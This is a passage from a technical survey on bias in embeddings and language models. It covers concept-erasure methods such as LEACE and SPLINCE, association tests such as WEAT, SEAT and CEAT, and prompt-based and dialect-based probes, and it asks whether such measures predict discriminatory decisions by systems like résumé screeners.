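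The same holds for perfect nonlinear erasure. If an embedding is independent of the group but still predicts a label associated with the group, it must contain some information about the group among people who share that label. This is the known conflict between statistical parity and equalised odds, applied to the embedding instead of the decisions. It may explain why the gap in true positive rates came back when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier, since that gap compares men and women within one profession.

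### How much the label already reveals

The task label alone gives some information about the group. If π₁ and π₀ are the two groups' positive-label rates and β = π₁ − π₀, the best AUC for guessing the group from the label is 1/2 + |β|/2. If 0.8 of men and 0.3 of women are invited, the best AUC is 0.75. For a man and a woman drawn at random, the chance that only the man was invited is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that they have the same label is 0.38. AUC counts ties as half, which gives 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75.

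An auditor might compare an attack's performance on the embeddings with this ceiling. Performance above the ceiling proves that the embeddings reveal more than the label does, but a lower result doesn't show whether they do. He and colleagues found an example in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without, so the ceiling was 0.886.

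The researchers compared LEACE with a variant they call task-conditional LEACE, which removes the difference between the group means within each label but leaves the association that comes from the label. This takes up to two directions instead of one. Fitting the variant requires each person's task label and protected attribute, but it needs neither for new embeddings. All figures in the table are AUCs.

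| What the predictor does | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detects a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detects a collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detects a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack from the embedding alone fell below the ceiling, and a linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5. Embeddings could pass both checks and still reveal a patient's treatment to anyone who knew the diagnosis. LEACE also made collapsed lungs harder for a linear predictor to detect, especially in patients with a tube, because it had to lower those patients' scores to close the gap between the groups. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three-quarters of this loss without making the tube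 noticeably easier to detect within a diagnosis.

Most of the 0.771 comes from nonlinear patterns, which LEACE's guarantee does not cover. To isolate the leakage that the theorem predicts, He and colleagues fitted both methods on the same embeddings they attacked, which rules out sampling error. A linear attacker given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. This leakage was therefore real but small, and the loss of accuracy for linear predictors was more serious. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the results for that group are imprecise.

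On CelebA, linear leakage grew with the association, as the theorem predicts. For one of the four image models, a linear attacker who knew the task label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third. In that third, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the main part of the damage from LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, most of them weakly associated, its improvement over LEACE was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

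He and colleagues are concerned with privacy and treat whatever the diagnosis reveals as permitted. That is reasonable for a hospital that trusts its diagnoses. It is a poor fit for the résumé screener, because the labels are recruiters' past invitations and task-conditional erasure would, by design, keep the association between those invitations and sex. If the recruiters were biased, overall erasure is the better target, even though it reduces accuracy in predicting whom they invited.

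### Preserving the task signal

Overall erasure can also damage useful information correlated with the group. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of a CV-screening program, where removing gender may make professions harder to identify. The paper's method, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an early version), adds a constraint to LEACE. It removes all covariance between the embedding and the protected attribute while leaving the embedding's covariance with the task label unchanged.

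One experiment compared LEACE and SPLINCE on Llama language models, using sentences about professions, such as one about a plumber. It measured how the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word changed with two scores for each profession, one for stereotypes and one for facts, such as a waitress being a woman. In the smallest Llama 2 model, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For the factual score, the multipliers were 15.71, 12.14 and 24.27. SPLINCE kept the model's use of facts but made it rely on them more than before.

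The benefit largely disappears when a company trains a new classifier on the erased embeddings. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers trained on their outputs without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions. The projections differ only in how they arrange the remaining information, and the new weights can undo that difference. With regularisation, SPLINCE did better than LEACE at identifying professors when profession and gender were strongly correlated. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that the AUC of retrained linear predictors differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE. Their theorem is especially relevant to SPLINCE, because a method that always keeps the task signal must leave conditional leakage whenever the label and the group are associated.

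Separating the concepts before erasing one of them may improve erasure. Pont and Garth (2026) report in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* that this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points at similar levels of leakage.

### Fairness for tasks nobody has specified

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee fairness for every task without access to the data on which people will use it. So a vendor that erases sex from a set of embeddings once cannot guarantee to every employer that they are fair. For some fairness criteria, the guarantee depends on the labels as well as the distribution of the applicants.

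For example, suppose erasure leaves a single yes-or-no feature, which half the men and half the women have, and an employer selects everyone who has it. If the qualified applicants for one job are exactly the people with the feature, the true positive rate is 100 per cent for both sexes. For another job, the qualified applicants might be the men with the feature and the women without it. The true positive rate is then 100 per cent for men and zero for women, although the applicants and their embeddings are the same. Researchers who report success with fair representations generally had access to the data distribution, and to the labels when their criterion required them.

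Knowing the task doesn't remove every conflict between fairness criteria. According to *Fair Representation* (2021), a representation can satisfy several group criteria exactly only when those criteria are compatible, and otherwise only approximately. The criteria were compatible in Elazar and Goldberg's main experiments because they balanced their tweets so that each task label was equally common in each group. Perfect removal would therefore have achieved statistical parity and equalised odds together.

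The recruiters invited 80 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, but a screener whose decisions are independent of sex must select the same share of each. If that share is 55 per cent, its decisions differ from the recruiters' for at least 25 per cent of each group. No other share gives a lower average across the two groups. Whether those disagreements are errors or corrections depends on why the recruiters invited men at a much higher rate.

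## Association tests for sentence encoders and language models

WEAT uses one fixed vector for each word on its lists. A résumé screener built on a language model such as BERT computes a new vector for "nurse" in every sentence, so an auditor running an association test on it has to choose both the sentences and which of the model's vectors to use. Each layer of BERT produces a vector for every word or word fragment and for a special marker at the start of the text. Classifiers often use the marker's vector as a summary of the whole text.

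If each of the four lists has five words and each word appears in only two sentences, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to pick one vector per word. Guo and Caliskan point out in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2020) that each choice gives its own effect size d.

Researchers have adapted WEAT to measure several different things. Some adaptations still score the model's vector representations. Others score the probability the model gives to each word that could fill a gap. Tests of current chatbots mostly score the text or decisions the model produces.

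### SEAT: words in template sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It puts each word from WEAT's lists into several short sentences, such as "This is Katie" or "There is love", turns each sentence into a single vector, and applies WEAT's formulas to these vectors. The sentence templates are "semantically bleached", which means they are intended to add almost no meaning of their own.

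The researchers tested seven encoders. The table shows d for four of them: averaged GloVe vectors and three contextual models (ELMo, the first GPT and BERT).

| Test | Input | GloVe average | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | Words | 1.50 | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | Sentences | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | Words | 1.41 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
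| European and African American names, pleasantness | Sentences | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | Words | 1.81 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Male and female names, career and family | Sentences | 1.74 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

These results are weak evidence that the contextual models are much less biased, because when the input was single words, none of the three significantly associated flowers with pleasantness more than insects. Writers describe flowers as pleasant far more often than insects, and a model trained on their text should pick this up. A test that misses this association could easily miss one between women and family too. May and colleagues warn that SEAT, like WEAT, can detect a bias but cannot show that there is none.

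May and colleagues also found results that made little sense. The mathematics and science tests use lists of the same size and concern nearly the same stereotype, so their p-values should be similar. For BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 on the mathematics test and 0.14 on the science test. For GPT, the values were 0.89 and 0.0001. Three tests of race use progressively shorter lists, which should make an association harder to detect, yet ELMo's p-value fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. They conclude that these encoders don't represent each list as one coherent concept, so a result may not carry over to other words for the same group. They also suspect that cosine similarity is a poor measure for such models.

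Sentences gave more significant results than single words but usually smaller effects. The results were probably more significant partly because each word enters the test several times, once per template, and the permutation test counts these near-copies as separate evidence.

Tests that used first names found significant associations more often than tests that used terms for the groups themselves, so a proxy could reveal more than an explicit mention of the group. The researchers also tried to reproduce a double bind from psychology, in which people see women as less likable when they clearly succeed in a male-dominated job and as less competent when their success is unclear. The test sentences described an engineer with superior technical skills. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant results came from the control sentences, in which women's names were associated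 with incompetence regardless of context.

*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) kept the sentence templates but used the vector of the word itself instead of the sentence's vector. This revealed associations that tests on sentence vectors had missed. The method still tested the representation and still relied on cosine similarity.

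### Why the cosine misleads in a narrow cone

Contextual vectors tend to point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), the vectors in almost every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone, which generally gets narrower in higher layers. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen words is almost 1.

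The earlier two-number example shows how this happens. "Nurse" (3, 4) had a cosine of 0.96 with "she" (4, 3) and 0 with "he" (4, −3). If all three words are given a third number, 50, the cosines become 0.9996 and 0.9901. The gap shrinks by a factor of about 100, although nothing about gender has changed.

WEAT's d would not change, because it has no fixed scale and every gap has shrunk by the same factor. But the sign of an association can reverse when the large number varies between words. If it is 15 for "she" and still 50 for "nurse" and "he", "nurse" has a cosine of 0.974 with "she" and 0.990 with "he", so the sign has reversed because of a number unrelated to gender.

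*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds such numbers in real models and calls them rogue dimensions. Between one and five of them drive nearly all the variation in similarity, and removing one often completely changed which pairs of words counted as similar. But these dimensions did not drive the model's behaviour, and they seemed to handle only a few things, such as punctuation and a word's position. Dimensions with little effect on what the model does can therefore dominate a cosine-based test.

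The paper recommends standardising the vectors, giving every dimension the same average and spread, before comparing them. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* proposes whitening the vectors, the same rescaling that LEACE uses. It argues against another remedy, removing the strongest principal components, because this discards information and requires the researcher to choose how many to remove for each model.

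### CEAT: a distribution of effect sizes

Guo and Caliskan replaced the templates with real sentences. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) collects sentences containing WEAT's words from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. It picks one sentence at random for each word, takes the word's vector in that sentence, and calculates d. It repeats this 10,000 times and pools the results with a random-effects model, a method for combining studies whose true effects may differ. Each result is weighted by 1/(V + σ²), where V is the variance within that sample and σ² is the variance between samples.

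| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Sampling real contexts is a clear improvement because it shows how much an association varies. Individual results for the same test ranged widely, and Guo and Caliskan conclude that the earlier results from templates were single draws from such a distribution of results.

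They also conclude that ELMo is the most biased of the four models and GPT-2 the least, and suggest that the more a model adapts a word's vector to its context, the weaker its general stereotypes become. But the first two rows suggest that the measure may be unreliable for GPT-2, since by this measure GPT-2 associates weapons with pleasantness more strongly than it does musical instruments. The researchers used GPT-2's top layer, where almost all cosines are close to 1, so its low scores for race and gender probably result more from the use of cosine similarity than from a lack of bias.

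The p-values are also hard to interpret, because the standard error shrinks as the number of samples grows, and the researchers can draw as many samples as they like from the same words and sentences. Five tests that were not significant with 1,000 samples became significant with 10,000. A d of 0.01 for names in GPT had a p-value below 0.01. The choice of sentences also affected the results more than the p-values indicate. When all four models received the same sentences, BERT's d for career and family dropped from 0.92 to 0.41.

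Guo and Caliskan used CEAT to study bias against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. In ELMo, the effect size d was 1.24 to 1.51 for stereotypes of African American and Mexican American women, compared with at most 0.49 for race alone. The choice of words inflates this difference somewhat, because the researchers used static embeddings to pick words strongly associated with these women, while the words in the race tests came from psychology.

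### Asking the model to fill a blank

BERT learned by predicting words that its developers had hidden from it, so a researcher can query those predictions and avoid cosines altogether. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, do this in three steps:

1. Hide the subject of "He is a programmer" and record the probability that BERT gives to "he".
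2. Hide "programmer" as well and record the probability of "he" again. This is the prior, which shows how much BERT favours "he" in such a sentence anyway.
3. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

The log-probability bias score is this number for "he" minus the same number for "she".

Correcting for the prior can reverse the direction of the measured association. With "is a doctor", BERT gives "he" a probability of 62 per cent and "she" 32 per cent. Suppose the priors were 60 and 20 per cent (invented figures). The score would be log(0.62/0.60) − log(0.32/0.20) = 0.03 − 0.47 = −0.44. "Doctor" would count as a female word because it raises the probability of "she" more. BERT would still choose "he" about twice as often. The score measures the effect of the word "doctor", so the uncorrected probabilities are more relevant to concerns about the text BERT would produce.

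Kurita and colleagues compared their score with WEAT on BERT in five of the original tests. WEAT's effect sizes ranged from 0.50 to 1.00, and none was significant at the 0.01 level. The new score's effect sizes ranged from 0.85 to 1.13, and all were significant. But the comparison was uneven. Only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary, so the WEAT race test used very short lists, and even GloVe's result was not significant with lists that short. The new score used "black" and "white" instead of names, and its significance test shuffled the longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. For race, WEAT gave the larger effect (1.00 against 0.89).

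The researchers then applied the score to words related to employment. It linked 88.5 per cent of highly paid job titles, 84 per cent of skills, 80 per cent of positive character traits and 79 per cent of negative ones more strongly with "he" than with "she". Because the figures for positive and negative traits are nearly the same, the cause looks more like the sentence frame, or a poorly estimated prior, than a collection of stereotypes.

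This test measures how readily BERT predicts a hidden word. Its relevance depends on the use, because a company that builds a classifier on BERT usually discards the part that predicts hidden words and trains a new layer on the vectors. Kurita and colleagues looked for a link between the test scores and a task in which a model built on BERT identified whom a pronoun referred to. The model linked female pronouns to neither person named more often than male pronouns (13.9 per cent against 11.5). This happened with female pronouns somewhat more often when the topic had a male score, but the correlation was only 0.207.

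### How far the tests agree

If these tests measured one underlying quantity, they should rank words and models in roughly the same order. To check this, in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) drew 20 random sets of stereotypically male and female professions, scored each set with BERT using eleven templates, and tested whether the templates agreed on which sets were more biased.

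With the sentence's vector, scores from the template "This is the ..." correlated significantly with scores from only four of the other ten templates, at 0.49 to 0.67, and some correlations were negative. Even "There is the ..." and "The ... is there", which contain the same words, agreed poorly. With the profession's own vector, "This is the ..." correlated significantly with seven of the other templates, at 0.63 to 0.97. This supports Tan and Celis's decision to use the word's own vector. It also suggests that many of SEAT's odd results came from the templates, which carry some meaning of their own.

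Delobelle and colleagues then compared whole tests across five models from the BERT family. SEAT, Tan and Celis's version and a third cosine-based test correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.89, but all three correlated negatively with the log-probability score, at −0.14 to −0.49. Five models are too few for precise figures, but a company could evidently get a more favourable result by switching from one kind of test to the other. Delobelle and colleagues recommend testing the finished system's decisions and avoiding embedding-based tests, with a partial exception for Tan and Celis's.

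A more controlled comparison changes a model in a known way and checks whether the tests detect the change. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of BERT on Wikipedia sentences edited to agree with gender stereotypes and another on the same sentences with the gendered words swapped. They scored both copies with WEAT and two collections of test sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet measures how often a model fills a gap with a stereotypical word instead of an anti-stereotypical one. CrowS-Pairs checks which of two sentences about different groups is more probable under the model. On both collections, a score of 50 indicates no preference.

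| Test | Trained towards stereotypes | Trained against them |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, science and arts (d) | 0.93 | −0.75 |
| StereoSet | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.9 | 52.8 |

Scores on all three tests moved in the right direction, so none of the tests measures only noise, and WEAT can work on BERT. But WEAT's word lists overlapped heavily with the words that the researchers had manipulated, which made the change easy to detect. The other two tests cover many more stereotypes, and their scores barely changed. An auditor who saw only the StereoSet scores would call both copies biased, while WEAT alone would suggest that the second had the opposite bias.

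### Word association as a prompt

The developers of many current models don't release the models' vectors or full probabilities, so auditors can only send prompts and read the answers. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed two tests for this situation and tried them on eight models trained to avoid offensive answers, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

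The Word Association Test gives the model a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and tells it to write either "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is the share of career words paired with Ben plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. If a model gives Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, its score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.57. A model that wrote "Ben" every time would score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a general preference for one name cancels out. The maximum is 1, and negative scores mean the model reverses the stereotype.

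Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested large language models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of them, even though the models show little bias when asked about the groups directly.

In the second test, the model makes a decision. For example, it might write short profiles of Ben and Julia, both managers, and then assign one to lead a workshop on work and the other a workshop on home. Bai and colleagues report that the word-association score predicted such decisions better than embedding-based measures did. They also argue that choosing between two people reveals more bias than judging each person separately.

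Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, describe this result as evidence that such tests are better at predicting "real-world bias". This overstates the result. Both tests prompt the same model, often with the same names and the same stereotype, and force a choice between two people, so some correlation between them is to be expected. Neither test involved real hiring decisions, and a screener that scores applicants one at a time is closer to the separate judgments, where Bai and colleagues expect less bias.

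Bai and colleagues also caution against comparing a model's score with a person's IAT result, because the two tests measure such different things. Abramski and colleagues try to make a comparison possible by giving people and models the same free-association task, in which a response to "cat" might be "dog". They connect the words into a network and simulate activation spreading through it from one word, which is how some psychologists explain why hearing a word makes a related one easier to recognise. They measure the association between a group and a stereotyped word by how much activation reaches that word from the group's name. Across gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party, they found some biases that models share with people and others that differ.

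Abramski and colleagues treat the network as a substitute for a model's internal representation. But the network is built entirely from the model's answers, so training that changes how the model responds to a group's name would change the network even if the model's internal associations stayed the same.

### What reasoning does to the scores

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before answering. Apsel and Jones gave the Word Association Test to four model families with and without such reasoning, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias and 50 runs for each.

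| Models | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The GPT result compares two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The Claude result isolates the effect of reasoning better because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. Claude's score fell by 69 per cent although its weights did not change. The test therefore measures behaviour under particular settings rather than a fixed set of associations. An auditor who tests a model with reasoning on learns little about how it behaves when a company turns reasoning off to save money.

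Apsel and Jones then tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words that are neutral in themselves but often appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" (near "peace" and "health") and "cause" (near "damage"). The models associated these words with pleasant and unpleasant ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. Reasoning also had little effect on stereotypes about skin tone and weight, where the test words, such as "dark" and "thin", have many uses unrelated to people. It had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt. These results fit Apsel and Jones's suggestion that reasoning lets a model apply what it learned in training about acceptable answers. A model may do this only when it recognises a sensitive topic, in which case reasoning would help little with a proxy that the model does not recognise.

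*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) stays closer to the original IAT by using questions with a right answer. Given a word such as "salary", the model must choose the pair that contains its category, for example "male and career" or "female and family". In half the trials the pairs go against the stereotype, and Cohen and Kincaid measure how much accuracy drops. They analyse refusals separately so that these are not mistaken for errors caused by the pairing.

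Almost all the answers were valid. On the career and family test, accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4 (about 7 answers out of 80), 1.7 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 points in GPT-5. The drops on the science test were smaller and followed the same order. Cohen and Kincaid conclude that such interference is not universal and suggest that differences in training may explain why. Reasoning could also contribute, because they used the default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer and Claude Sonnet 4 does not.

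Asking a model to reflect can change its vectors too, since contextual vectors depend on the earlier conversation. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open models judge descriptions of a person that combined twelve characteristics, such as age, race and social class. They then told the models to check their understanding for stereotypes. They projected the vector for "person" onto a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words, to avoid the problems with cosine similarity.

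After reflection, the variance in pleasantness between descriptions fell by an average of 73 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, which is a drop of roughly half to two-thirds in standard deviation. But in every model, the gap between the two groups grew in some categories. The choice of vector also mattered. In Llama 3, the projection had a correlation of 0.86 with people's ratings of how pleasant words are when the researchers used the last fragment of each word, but only 0.41 when they used the first.

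### Matched guise probing: dialect as a proxy for race

The tests described so far identify a group by its name or by first names associated with it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) uses neither. It adapts the matched guise technique, which linguists developed in the 1960s. In the original technique, listeners hear the same person speak in two languages or dialects, believe they are hearing two people, and judge the character of each.

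The researchers took tweets written in African American English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, and paired them with versions in standard American English that have the same meaning. One of the differences is the use of "be" for habitual actions, as in "they be feeling". They asked language models to complete a sentence about the kind of person who would say each text, and compared the probabilities of various adjectives. For each adjective, the score is the average of

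log [ P(adjective | African American English) / P(adjective | standard English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4 per cent after one version and 0.2 per cent after the other, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. Dividing one probability by the other corrects for the model giving some adjectives higher probabilities in general, much as dividing by the prior does in Kurita and colleagues' score.

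The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the dialect with adjectives such as "lazy", "dirty" and "ignorant". These associations resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists recorded among American students in the 1930s. When the prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable adjectives. Training on human feedback had improved the models' explicit descriptions of the group without removing the negative associations with its dialect. Overt prejudice decreased with model size, while covert prejudice increased.

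Adjective probabilities measure only which adjectives a model is likely to produce, so Hofmann and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. In invented murder cases, they sentenced 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second to death.

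This is the clearest demonstration of proxy use among these tests. The researchers changed the dialect, kept the meaning the same and observed the output, which is close to the intervention do(Q = q) in Kilbertus and colleagues' definition. Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race, since many Black Americans do not speak this one and some other people do. The adjectives match old stereotypes, which suggests that the models react to the dialect because of its link to race, as Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires. A general bias against non-standard grammar could explain part of the effect, but it would not so readily explain why the adjectives match stereotypes of one group.

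The trials were artificial, and the percentages describe models that companies have since replaced. The method works without the model's vectors or any record of applicants' race. An auditor of the résumé screener could rewrite cover letters in another dialect, keep the qualifications the same, and compare the scores.

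## Whether measured association predicts discriminatory decisions

An auditor who rewrites a cover letter and compares the two scores sees how the screener behaves. An auditor who has only an association score must infer that behaviour, usually by an argument like this:

1. The representation contains an association between a group and something relevant to the decision, and the test measures it.
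2. The system that makes the decisions relies on that part of the representation.
3. A higher test score therefore means more unequal treatment.

There is strong evidence that embeddings contain associations with protected attributes, although poorly chosen word lists can distort the measurement. It is much less certain whether a system that uses the embeddings to make decisions relies on those associations. Even if it does, the measured association isn't enough to predict discriminatory decisions, because two systems can rely on the same association to different degrees.

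Suppose men's names score 0.2 higher than women's along some direction in one set of vectors, and the screener built on that set gives the direction a weight of 1. In another set the difference is only 0.1, but the screener built on it gives the direction a weight of 3. The first screener gives men 0.2 extra points and the second gives them 0.3, so the weaker association comes with the larger gap. A measured association is evidence that a screener could use the direction as a proxy for gender, but how much it does so depends on the weight.

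### Making the vectors more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier research on whether reducing bias in embeddings also reduces it in the systems that use them. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, measured the vectors' bias with WEAT, then trained a system on them and measured the system's bias. They repeated this with altered vectors, producing hundreds of trained models to compare.

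They altered some vectors by changing the training text. Deleting some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", made the vectors less biased, and deleting sentences that contradicted it made them more biased. They also adjusted finished vectors with Attract-Repel, an algorithm that pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes others apart. They avoided methods that remove a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that these leave stereotyped words clustered together.

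One task was coreference resolution, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, where "he" or "she" refers to someone identified by occupation, sometimes in line with a stereotype and sometimes against it. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers measured bias as a gap between groups in recall (the true positive rate) or precision (the share of positive predictions that are right).

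| Task | Correlation with WEAT, word2vec | Correlation with WEAT, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, English | Moderate and positive | None |
| Hate speech against men and women, English | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | None | Negative for precision |
| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall with altered text only |

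WEAT scores and gaps in recall showed no overall correlation in the English tweets, but they were correlated within each method of changing the scores. Higher scores went with larger gaps when the researchers used Attract-Repel, and with smaller gaps when they altered the training text. A company that reported a fall in WEAT could therefore have made its system fairer or less fair, depending on the method it used.

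The choice of embedding method also affected precision before any alteration. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText vectors, but 4 points lower with word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets. The Spanish results are less certain than the English ones because they rest on fewer data points, and the researchers think the one positive correlation for migrants is probably noise.

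Because of these results, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against measuring models with WEAT. Anyone relying on it would have to find a combination of word lists, embedding method, task and debiasing method for which it works, and finding one requires measuring the system's bias anyway.

### Matching the words to the task

The usual reply is that WEAT and the tasks measured different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that WEAT's mathematics and arts test concerns school subjects, whereas WinoBias concerns occupations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered WEAT and WinoBias as closely matched as possible because both involve careers, but WEAT's career list contains words such as "salary" and "office", while the WinoBias sentences are about workers such as physicians and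 secretaries.

Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors for each comparison. When they calculated WEAT from the occupations in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her", its rank correlation with the system's bias was 0.83 to 0.91 for both word2vec and fastText. With WEAT's original word lists, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.11.

This is good evidence that an association score can predict a system's behaviour, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers altered the vectors using expanded versions of the same occupation lists they used for WEAT and the pronoun task. A company that corrects the vectors for "nurse" and "secretary" can't conclude that its screener will treat "caregiver" fairly. The two scores also didn't reach zero together. When WEAT was zero, the system still did about 10 points better on stereotypical sentences than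 on the others, so WEAT alone would not have revealed a substantial bias.

Matching the words made much less difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao chose hateful words, words typical of tweets about men or women, and words typical of tweets that sounded white or African American. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. All eight correlations with precision and recall had the sign they had predicted, which suggests a weak relationship. But only one was significant at the 0.05 level, without correction for the number of tests.

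They suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Resolving a pronoun means connecting it to an occupation, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Résumé screening seems closer to hate speech detection, because a screener combines hundreds of words and the meaning of each depends on the others.

### Nineteen contextual models

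Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. Their intrinsic measures were CEAT, StereoSet and Kurita and colleagues' log-probability approach. Their extrinsic measures covered how often a classifier wrongly marked harmless comments about each group as toxic, and how toxic or negative the models' own text about each group was. They calculated how much each measure's scores varied between groups, then checked whether models with more variation on one measure also had more on another.

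With the original word lists, the correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were both positive and significant. Replacing CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones raised eight of its nine correlations with the toxicity measures and left one unchanged. The largest increase was from 0.21 to 0.91, for gender and the toxicity of generated text, but many of the nine correlations were still not significant.

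Matching the groups covered by the two measures also helped a little. For race, it raised the correlation between StereoSet and stereotypes in generated text from −0.18 to 0.08 (p = 0.80). These results support Katô and Miyao's point about matching, but also show that matching is often not enough.

Extrinsic measures are unstable too, which is part of the difficulty. In a small test with GPT-2, Cao and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how varied the generated text is, from 0.5 to 1. The share of negative sentences rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. An intrinsic score can't predict such a change, because the model itself is the same.

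### Gender that a new final layer can use again

A probe may predict discriminatory decisions better than an association test, because it measures all the gender information it can find instead of how close a few chosen words are. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on ordinary and debiased data, then measured each version's bias and how easily a probe could extract gender from its vectors.

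They measure extractability by compression. The probe learns from a few labelled examples, predicts the gender labels of the next batch, learns from that batch too, and so on. The sooner it predicts well, the fewer bits it takes to record the remaining labels. A compression of 4 means the labels take a quarter of the bits they would need without the vectors.

On the pronoun task, compression accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and other sentences, compared with 25 per cent for CEAT. This is weaker support for the probe than it looks, because the correlation depends heavily on the contrast between two clusters of debiasing methods. The versions trained on extra sentences with the genders swapped had an average compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the other versions had a compression of about 2 and a gap of about 7 points. Compression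 also had an advantage because it used the same sentences as the pronoun task, as Orgad and colleagues acknowledge.

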